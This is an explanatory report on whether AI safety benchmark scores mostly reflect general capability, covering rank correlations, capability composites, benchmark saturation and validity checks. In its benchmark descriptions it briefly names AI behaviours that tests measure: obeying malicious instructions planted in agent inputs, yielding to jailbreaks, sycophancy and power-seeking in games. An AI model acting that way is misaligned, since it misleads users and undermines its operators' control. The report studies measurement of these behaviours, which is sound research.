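# Does general capability explain AI safety benchmark scores? How the answer depends on which models are tested

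## What is compared, and why the choice of models matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write text of their own. Some benchmarks measure capability, meaning how much a model knows and how well it reasons. Others measure safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime or keeps to its task when someone tries to trick it. Across a group of models, safety scores often rise or fall with capability scores, although people often treat the two as separate facts about a model. How closely the scores are related depends on which models are in the group.

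This matters for at least two uses of a safety score, starting with ranking. *LeakScale* (2026) notes that people use benchmark scores to rank systems, choose between them and, increasingly, inform decisions to deploy them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who chooses a model to run an agent (a program that acts through software tools) by comparing the candidates on one safety score. If that score mostly tracks capability, the comparison mostly repeats a ranking by capability.

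The other use is to claim that safety has improved from one generation of models to the next. A company can train a larger model, see its safety score go up and advertise the rise as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this practice "safetywashing" in the title of their paper.

### Two capability tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). One easy question is how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100 (the answer is 76). In a hard one, test-takers see a patient's blood results after thyroid surgery and must choose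 which damaged blood vessel explains them.

Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The prompt usually contains five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the question to be answered. The model's answer is the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability, and its score is the percentage of questions it gets right. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on educated guesses.

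The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9% on MMLU. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), ten leading models averaged 89.2% on English questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the test. There may not be much room for higher scores, since Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors.

GPQA is narrower and harder. David Rein and colleagues built it from 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search would not give away the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half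 an hour per question. Most researchers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page is now 96.3%, from GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", which means that the top models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The testing firm Vals AI has stopped running it on new models for that reason, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. Saturation matters for any method that uses rank order. The test has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. First and third place in Artificial Analysis' ranking are one point apart, so two questions could reorder the leaders.

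### What a safety test contains

Safety benchmarks vary more. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common kind as a list of prompts that request dangerous information or illegal advice. The model responds to each prompt, and a second program, the judge, marks the response as safe or unsafe. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 440 such prompts in 44 categories of risk, and its judge classifies whether the model complied or refused. Llama Guard, a judge from Meta, instead checks the response for harmful content. These two criteria can give different results when a model explains why a request is dangerous and points to sources of help, because the response is not a flat refusal but is not harmful.

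Other benchmarks concern agents, including the four that Wang and colleagues examined. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent will carry out. InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it works with. R-Judge has a model read a record of an agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. All four scores could be labeled "safety", but there is no strong reason to expect a model that does well on one to do well on the others.

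Some safety benchmarks report successful attacks and others report refusals, so researchers first reverse some of the scales to make a higher score always mean a safer model. In this report, a safety score is a model's result on a safety benchmark after this step.

### The model panel and the correlation

A study's model panel is the set of models whose scores it compares. Panels vary widely in size. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses the MMLU answers of 4,272 models from an archived public leaderboard. Wang and colleagues, who had to run the safety tests themselves, had up to 22 models from nine developers. AgentHarm works only with models that can use software tools, which left 19, and 18 models had usable results on all three of the benchmarks with broad coverage. A panel like this contains the models that the researchers could access and afford to run,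 and that completed the test, so it is not a random sample.

For each model in the panel the researcher needs a safety score and a capability score, which is one number that summarises performance on tests such as MMLU and GPQA. The capability correlation, as Ren and colleagues define it, is the Spearman correlation between the two across the panel. Spearman's method throws away the scores themselves and keeps only the order. It ranks the models on capability, ranks them again on safety, and measures how well the two rankings agree:

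$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result, ρ (rho), ranges from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to +1, when the rankings are identical. A value of 0 means there is no tendency either way. The formula holds only when no two models tie. When models tie, researchers give them their average rank and compute an ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the ranks. Without ties, this method gives the same answer as the formula.

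In an invented example, five models, A to E, are ranked on capability and safety, with 1 being the least capable or least safe. Their capability ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and their safety ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. We then add a sixth model, F, which is more capable and less safe than the other five.

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank, five models | d² | Safety rank, six models | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
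| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 6 | – | – | 1 | 25 |
| Sum | | | 4 | | 34 |

With five models, ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. With six, ρ = 1 − (6 × 34)/(6 × 35), or about 0.03. The only change to A to E is that adding F moves each of them up one place in the safety ranking. A researcher would report from the first panel that more capable models are clearly safer, and from the second that there is almost no relation.

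If F had been the safest model instead, ρ would have risen to 0.89. If the researcher keeps the unsafe F but drops A, perhaps because A is old and no longer used, ρ becomes negative, at −0.10. It makes no difference whether F is far less safe than the others or only slightly less safe, because ρ depends only on the models' ranks. Each of these values correctly describes its own panel, but it would be a mistake to treat any of them as a fact about AI models in general.

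### Why the two scores might move together

Even on a reasonable panel, a high correlation has at least three possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

- The safety test partly measures capability. Judging the record of an agent's actions, as in R-Judge, takes reading comprehension as well as any sense of what is dangerous. Weakness can also pass for danger: Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe models that answered harmful requests with a meaningless single letter, which the automatic judge often marked as unsafe.
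- Capability itself changes how safely a model behaves. This can work in either direction. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands.
- Some third variable drives both. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have had more time to work on safety. A developer with money and skilled staff can put effort into both at once.

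How far either use of a safety score is justified depends on which explanation holds. If capability makes models behave more safely, then a ranking that follows capability is still a ranking by safety, and the new generation is safer, although its developer can't credit safety research for that. If the test partly measures reading ability, the ranking is misleading and the claimed improvement in safety may not be real. If release date or developer effort explains the pattern, the ranking of existing models may still be accurate, but it gives no reason to expect the next capable model, from a less careful developer, to fit the pattern.

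Papers on the subject often call the whole problem "capability confounding", a convenient but imprecise phrase. In the simplest sense, a confounder is a third variable that influences two others and so makes them move together. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) begins with the traditional statistical definition, in which a confounder is a variable that precedes the supposed cause, is associated with it, and is also associated with the outcome among cases where the supposed cause is the same. This definition is too broad, because holding some such variables fixed creates bias instead of removing it. The paper instead defines a confounder as a member of a set of prior variables that removes bias when researchers hold the whole set fixed, but fails to do so if they leave any member out.

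On any of these versions, a variable is a confounder only for a particular effect, so whether capability is one depends on the question. If the question is how capability affects safety, release date and developer effort can be confounders, but capability cannot be one because it is the supposed cause. If the question is how a new safety technique affects safety scores, capability is a confounder if developers mostly apply the technique to models that were already more capable. If the technique itself makes models more capable, capability is instead a step between the technique and the score, and adjusting for it leaves out the part of the technique's effect that comes through capability.

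A safety test that partly measures capability is yet another kind of problem, because the fault is in the measurement. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls the property in doubt "construct validity", the social scientists' term for whether a test reflects what it is supposed to measure.

Kearns treats model size as a cause of capability, and capability as a cause of benchmark scores. Size does not confound the relation between capability and safety if it affects safety scores only by making models more capable, but it does if developers also give their largest models the most safety training.

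### Across models and within one model

A capability correlation compares different models with one another. What happens when a developer makes one particular model more capable is a separate question. Psychologists make the same distinction. For example, *Ordinal state‐trait regression for intensive longitudinal data* distinguishes between whether people who are more focused on average are also happier on average and whether a given person is happier when more focused. The two answers can differ, as *Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention on Rumination, Negative Affect* stresses.

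König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give the question about a single model an exact form. Let ψ be a training recipe, meaning everything the developer controls (architecture, data, random seeds and so on), and let a be some change to it. The effect of the change on an outcome y, such as a safety score, is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi]$$

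or the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, for that recipe. To measure this directly, someone has to train the model both ways, which at the largest scale costs too much. Comparing published models is the cheap substitute. It is an observational study, in which the models differ in many respects at once, and König and colleagues single out calendar time as a prominent confounder, since architecture and training data have both changed over the years. The effect of a change can also differ from one family of models to another, and a pooled comparison averages over those differences.

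The formula also shows that no one can directly make a model "more capable". A developer can add parameters, add data, or train longer on mathematics problems. Each of these changes might raise the capability score by the same amount but affect safety differently.

The two relations can even have opposite signs. Imagine three developers, each of which trains a model and then a more capable version of it. From least to most capable, the six models have safety ranks 2, 1, 4, 3, 6 and 5, where 6 is the safest and each successive pair comes from one developer. The correlation between capability and safety ranks across the panel is 0.83 because the developers with more capable models are also more careful, even though each developer made its own model less safe by making it more capable.

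## How general capability is measured

A capability correlation requires one capability number for each model in the panel. Researchers produce that number in several ways, from a single exam result to a statistical scale built on dozens of benchmarks. The choice of method can change which of two models ranks as more capable when they are close in capability, but it rarely matters when they are far apart.

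### One test, or the average of several

The simplest capability score is the result of one test. For image-recognition models, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on ImageNet, a standard picture-labelling test. Anyone can check such a score, but every flaw in the test affects it. It also has sampling error, since a model that gets 60% on 198 questions could easily have got 57% or 63% on another 198 of the same kind. Wang and colleagues put the typical standard error at 3.3 percentage points for GPQA Diamond and 1.6 for the 500 MMLU questions they used. Their models' scores varied much more than that, with standard deviations of 18.2 and 8.7 points, so this error could change the order of models with similar scores but not greatly alter the overall ranking.

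Averaging several tests reduces the error, but a plain average of percentages has a hidden weighting. With those two standard deviations, GPQA would have about twice as much influence on the ranking as MMLU. Researchers therefore standardise first. For model i and test j,

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

where x is the raw score, x̄ is the panel's average on that test and s is its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues' capability score is the mean of a model's standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. A model that is one standard deviation above average on MMLU and exactly average on GPQA gets 0.5.

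The average and the standard deviation both come from the panel, so adding models changes every model's score. It can also reorder the original models if the new ones widen the spread on one test more than on the other. The effect may be small in practice. When Wang and colleagues rescaled their capability score on a larger panel, one of their correlations for the original models changed from −0.44 to −0.45.

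### The first principal component

A mean of standardised scores gives every test the same weight, while principal component analysis (PCA) calculates the weights from the data.

1. They put the scores in a table B, with one row for each model and one column for each test.
2. They standardise each column to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. They look for the direction in which the models differ most. In practice this is a list of weights, one per test, whose squares add up to 1. Out of all such lists, they take the one that makes the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. It is the first principal component, PC₁.
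4. They project each model onto that direction, which means multiplying its standardised scores by the weights and adding up the results:

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,w_j$$

where w is the weight on test j. Their 12 tests included MMLU, school and competition mathematics, common-sense puzzles and medical exam questions. Among the scores they list for chat models, the highest is 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B, and the lowest is −7.56, for a very small Qwen model. Zero is the panel's average, so these numbers mean nothing outside the panel.

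PCA often gives nearly the same result as a plain average. With only two tests that correlate positively, the two weights are always equal, so the first component ranks the models exactly as the mean of the standardised scores does. With five tests, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports weights between 0.44 and 0.46. The choice of tests probably matters more than whether PCA or a plain average is used to combine them.

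PCA also measures how much of the variation in scores a single number captures. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. When one dimension accounts for most of the shared variation among tests, researchers call it a general factor, a term from the study of human intelligence.

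The share depends on how many tests there are as well as on how strongly they correlate. If every pair of b tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1+(b-1)\,r}{b}$$

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between capability tests for chat models. With 12 tests, the formula gives 70.2%, close to the actual figure. If the tests were unrelated (r = 0), it would give 8% for 12 tests but 25% for four, and in a small panel chance raises the share further. A large share from only a few tests is therefore less impressive.

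### A latent scale

PCA needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Such complete tables are rare because developers stop running old tests on new models, and nobody runs new tests on old ones. Krakauer collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks but could fill fewer than half of the cells. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core tests.

A latent scale avoids this by treating capability as a hidden quantity that the scores reflect. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains:

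$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

C is the capability of model m and D is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a predicted score of 73%, and a model three units above it has a predicted score of 95%.

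Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Two models with no test in common can still be compared through other models that took both sets of tests. The equation only fixes capabilities relative to difficulties, so the researchers used WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, to set the zero point and unit. The public index uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value, which can shift slightly when results for other models are added.

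One way to check a scale like this is to test whether it predicts an external measure. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone.

The equation assumes that a single number captures a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they assumed it for simplicity. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

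### Training compute as a stand-in

Some researchers measure general capability by the amount of computation used in training instead of by test scores. Ren and colleagues did this alongside their main method. When no figure had been published, they estimated it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and by six. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would come to 1.2 × 10²³ operations. They obtained estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models.

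Measuring capability by compute avoids faults that a capability benchmark could share with the safety test, such as a question format that weak models handle badly. Ren and colleagues got nearly the same results with compute as with their capability score. On two benchmarks of human preference, the correlations with the two measures differed by about 0.01. This agreement is expected if, as Kearns argues, the first component extracted from benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size.

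Compute is a less reliable guide to capability for recent models. Ho and colleagues find that training methods have become more efficient, so the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model. Many developers also no longer publish their compute figures. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) could match only 58 models to compute estimates. For those models, adjusting for both compute and release date shrank the general factor no more than adjusting for release date alone.

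### How strong the general factor is

Models' scores on different capability tests are strongly correlated. Epoch AI computed the Spearman correlation for every pair among 17 benchmarks (its method note counts 15) and found a median of 0.73. Correlations were modestly higher within categories such as mathematics or coding (median 0.79) than between them (0.68). Some of these correlations are based on very few models, since a pair of benchmarks needed only five in common.

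Larger panels give similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Factor analysis is related to PCA and is meant to separate what tests share from what is specific to each. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark's correlation with that factor (its loading) was above 0.76. Zhu's data are the most recent, from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot.

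| Panel | Models | Tests | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90.0% |

Zhu's 96 rows include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. For comparison, Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical figure for human intelligence tests.

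The figures are higher partly because these panels mix old and new models. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose results span a wide range of model release dates. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose ranking is more likely to vary from test to test.

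Krakauer estimated the size of this effect by fitting a straight-line time trend to each test and repeating the PCA on what was left. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment with factor analysis, and the first factor's share of the variation that tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for that drop included zero. Newer models really are better, so neither result shows that the share removed by the adjustment was an illusion. But on a panel that spans several years, a capability score largely reflects when a model came out.

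The general factor also misses some structure in the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the capabilities index. The first component explained only about half of the variance, perhaps because these benchmarks are more varied, or because the analysis estimated many missing scores. The second component gave positive weights to tests of agents that operate computers or do office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". This second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data.

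A single capability score can be the same for a model that is strong at agentic tasks and one that is strong at mathematics. This matters for safety research because many newer safety benchmarks test agents. Wang and colleagues call their average of MMLU and GPQA a "static-knowledge composite" for this reason. The general capability factor is also general only across the tests that people usually run. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a picture-based version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which the test-taker completes a visual pattern. Scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks.

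### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He split the models by release date and ran a separate PCA on each group, using scores on MMLU, two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and a coding test (HumanEval).

| Release period | Models | Average correlation between tests | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
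| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers at first all relied on larger models and more data, and later began to specialise. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the last period.

The 64% figure is weak evidence for or against a general factor. With only four models, two unrelated tests will often show a correlation of around 0.6, positive or negative. If all four tests were unrelated and scores were normally distributed, the first component would still explain between half and two-thirds of the variance on average, so 64% is about what chance would produce. It is also compatible with a strong general factor that happens not to show in these four models. Krakauer acknowledges in his appendix that his significance test cannot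 be applied to a group this small, and he describes the second dimension in this period as only suggestive.

The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is better supported, because in both groups the first component was far larger than in randomly shuffled data. This shows that each period had a general factor, but not that the periods differed. With panels of only eight and seven models, a fall in the correlation between any two tests from 0.90 to 0.73 would be well within sampling error. In Zhu's much larger and later panel, the first component still explains 79.4% of the variance, which is evidence against a collapse, though that panel also mixes release dates. Some weakening among models of the same age seems plausible, but Krakauer's groups are too small to show whether it happened.

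### When the anchors saturate

An anchor, meaning a capability test that goes into the capability score, can rank models only if their scores on it differ clearly. In Vals AI's GPQA Diamond ranking of 1 September 2026, the top 26 models scored between 90.2% and 95.5%, a gap of about ten questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 93.43%. The standard error of a score at that level is about 1.8 points, so much of the order within this group could be due to chance.

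MMLU is in a similar position. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores up to December 2025 and estimated that MMLU results were levelling off at about 94%. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty, so a model that missed only those would score a similar 93.5%. Fitted ceilings can be too low, however. Krakauer's curve for GPQA levelled off at 92%, but Artificial Analysis' page lists a score well above that for GPT-6 Astra.

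In Ho and colleagues' equation, the curve relating capability to benchmark score is steepest at a score of 50%. At 95% it is about a fifth as steep, so the same gain in capability adds about a fifth as many points. Sampling error also shrinks near the ceiling, but by less, so a test with a given number of questions measures a model's capability about 2.3 times less precisely at 95% than at 50%. Precision falls in the same way at the bottom of the scale, where every weak model scores near zero on a very hard test.

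Saturation does the most damage when all the models in a panel score near the ceiling. Their capability ranks are then partly random, which pulls the capability correlation towards zero even when safety and capability are closely related. Saturation matters less when the panel has a wide range of models, because the test still separates the weak from the strong. It was not a problem in Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models from 2024 and 2025, where published GPQA scores ran from 28% to 77%, but it would be in a study of the latest models with the same anchors.

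Researchers can switch to harder tests, but their capability scores are then not directly comparable with those in older studies. A latent scale reduces this problem by linking old and new benchmarks, and it gives more weight to the most informative ones. Epoch AI gives a model a separate score in a field such as mathematics only if the model has at least two benchmark results between 5% and 95%.

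### Measured and published anchor scores

Anchor scores come from the researchers' own tests or from figures that developers publish. Published figures are free, but developers may use different prompts, allow different amounts of reasoning or report only their best results. Krakauer relied mainly on developers' reports. Epoch AI combines these reports with its own tests and independent leaderboards, partly to limit the effect of selective reporting.

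Wang and colleagues tried both in their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, starting with published scores and later replacing them with their own measurements. They gave every model the same 500 MMLU questions without worked examples and the same 198 GPQA questions with room to reason step by step. As a check, they ran a PCA on the two anchors and three safety scores together, and required MMLU to have a loading of at least 0.6 on the first component. The loading was 0.74 with their own measurements but 0.42 with the published scores, which would have failed the check. The squared loading is the share of the variation in MMLU scores that the component accounts for, about 55% with their own measurements and 18% with the published scores.

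The models were the same, so the change came from the anchor scores. The most likely cause is inconsistent testing conditions, which add differences between models that are unrelated to capability. These differences also weaken any later attempt to adjust safety scores for capability. The new loading may also be somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues ran the anchors through the same software as the safety tests, and a model that works badly with that software could lose points on every test.

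Published scores are sometimes reliable. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond results for eight leading models, one per developer, with its own measurements and found no significant differences. GPT-5's published score, for example, was 85.7%, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, however, a 4-point discrepancy in a single model could have gone undetected, and that is enough to move the model past several others in a closely packed ranking. The comparison also covered only GPQA, so published MMLU scores could still have larger inconsistencies.

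## Which safety scores rise with capability on a fixed panel

When researchers run many safety benchmarks on the same models, differences in how strongly the benchmarks correlate with capability can't come from the choice of models. In 2024, Ren and colleagues published the first large comparison of this kind. Scores on about half of their safety benchmarks had a strong positive correlation with capability, while scores on several others fell as capability rose.

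### The 2024 comparison

They ran the safety benchmarks on their panels of 26 chat models and 27 base models, and used the first principal component of their twelve capability tests as the capability score. All were open models from spring 2024 or earlier, and eight in each panel came from one family, Qwen 1.5.

Ren and colleagues left out closed models because these did not work with some of their software. They compared GPT-4o with the open models on ten of the twelve capability tests, and it scored clearly higher than all of them. The results therefore cover only models less capable than the leading ones at the time the paper appeared.

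The table lists some of the capability correlations. Ren and colleagues report them as percentages, so the 0.79 for MT-Bench is 78.7% in their paper. With so few models, a difference of 0.1 between two rows means little.

| Benchmark | A model scores well if it... | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long texts | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | recognises what most people consider wrong | 0.82 | 0.70 |
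| ANLI | draws correct inferences from sentences chosen to fool older models | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Chatbot Arena | wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 | – |
| Discrim-Eval | makes similar decisions about people from different groups | 0.33 | 0.14 |
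| CrowS-Pairs | shows little preference for stereotypes | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| GCG attack | resists a computer-generated string added to a harmful request | −0.28 | −0.62 |
| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts that people wrote to defeat refusals | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| TAP attack | resists prompts that another AI model has refined | −0.43 | −0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −0.46 | −0.54 |
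| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | fails questions on knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.89 | −0.91 |

Several benchmarks near the top are exams with right answers. Ren and colleagues count QuALITY as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do). They count GPQA (0.78) for the same reason, although Wang and colleagues use it as an anchor. The finding that about half of safety benchmarks track capability therefore depends partly on a broad definition of a safety benchmark. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are stronger evidence because people cite them as measures of morality, honesty and alignment (how well a model follows its operators' goals).

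Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how a model tends to behave may not. ETHICS fits the first part of this pattern, and MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy fit the second. They caution against relying on the distinction without measuring, and their own results support that caution. Within ETHICS, the correlation with capability for chat models ranges from 0.39 on questions about duties to 0.75 on questions about which outcome is better.

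Tests of resistance to attack also differ in how their scores relate to capability. AdvGLUE takes an existing language test, GLUE, and adds typos, swapped words and other changes meant to confuse the model. Its capability correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the original GLUE tasks, so adding the attacks did not weaken the correlation. Scores on jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, correlated negatively with capability. Both kinds of test are called "adversarial robustness", and a researcher could easily have argued in advance that both would relate to capability in the same way.

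### What counts as a high correlation

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they report that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. The paper's own capability tests correlate with one another at an average of 0.675 among chat models.

Comparing safety benchmarks with the 0.675 figure makes them look somewhat closer to capability than they are. That figure describes pairs of single tests, whereas a capability correlation compares one benchmark with a composite of twelve tests, which contains less noise. Among chat models, the twelve tests correlate with the composite at 0.83 on average, from 0.62 for competition mathematics to 0.90 for medical exam questions. These correlations are slightly inflated because each test is part of the composite. By this stricter standard, QuALITY, ETHICS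 and TruthfulQA still look like ordinary capability tests, but Chatbot Arena only matches competition mathematics, the least typical of the twelve.

Another problem is that Ren and colleagues sometimes apply the 0.40 cut-off to negative correlations. They describe MACHIAVELLI as having a low capability correlation, although all three values fall between −0.46 and −0.53. A correlation of −0.5 is as strong as one of +0.5. Their choice makes sense if the worry is safetywashing, since a company can't advertise a larger model as safer when its score has gone down, but it makes less sense for working out what the benchmark measures.

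WMDP's safety score is the reverse of a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security. The score's correlation with capability is −0.89, so accuracy on the exam rises with capability about as closely as accuracy on the medical questions in the capability score does. Ren and colleagues correctly conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, but across this panel its score is still close to a reversed measure of general knowledge.

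### Where chat and base models agree

Ren and colleagues say that their results do not change markedly with base models, which is true for most of the table. In both panels, preference, moral knowledge, misconceptions and reading correlate highly with capability, while sycophancy and dangerous knowledge correlate clearly negatively.

Jailbreaks are the main exception. The correlations are mildly negative among chat models and strongly negative among base models. The same gap appears without jailbreaks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used to test refusals, where the correlation is −0.18 for chat models and −0.66 for base models. A likely reason is that base models haven't been trained to refuse, so more capable ones give more useful answers to harmful requests. In chat models, the result also depends on how thoroughly the developer trained the model to refuse.

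The correlation between CrowS-Pairs scores and capability switches sign between the two panels, though it stays below 0.40 in size in both. For IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, the correlation is 0.17 among base models and 0.58 among chat models.

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the paper for an online forum. In the discussion below the post, adamk wrote that an earlier draft had put more emphasis on a "model class", meaning the mix of training techniques behind a model. He thought the method made most sense within one class, or even one family of models. He had expected larger and more consistent differences between base and chat models than the data showed.

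### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists check both how a test relates to things it is not supposed to measure and whether it agrees with other tests meant to measure the same thing. Correlating a safety benchmark with general capability covers only the first of these.

Convergent validity means that different measures of one concept agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different concepts agree less. If refusal is a single property of a model, two refusal benchmarks should rank models in a similar order, and they should agree with each other more than either agrees with a mathematics test. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both kinds of validity by measuring every concept with every method and putting all the correlations in one table. The table shows whether scores agree because they measure the same concept or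 only because they use the same method.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. All the models were trained as assistants, and those with public sizes ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Only seven were also in Ren and colleagues' chat panel, so the study is close to an independent check.

AI benchmarks do not fit the 1959 design neatly. Nobody has varied concept and method systematically, and there is no refusal benchmark whose validity is so well established that it can serve as the standard for the rest. Desai and colleagues therefore compared groups of benchmarks:

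1. They gave each benchmark one of eleven labels, based on what its creators said it measured. Four labels were for capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven were for safety (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias).
2. They removed eight benchmarks. On four, the best models barely stood out from the middle of the panel, and on the other four, problems with the format of the answers distorted the ranking. This left 48.
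3. They computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of benchmarks, which makes 1,128 pairs.
4. They averaged the correlations for pairs that shared a label and for pairs that did not, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole families of models.

Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed well, and their average correlation was 0.29 higher than that of safety benchmarks with the same label. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model that looks unbiased on one bias benchmark may look biased on another.

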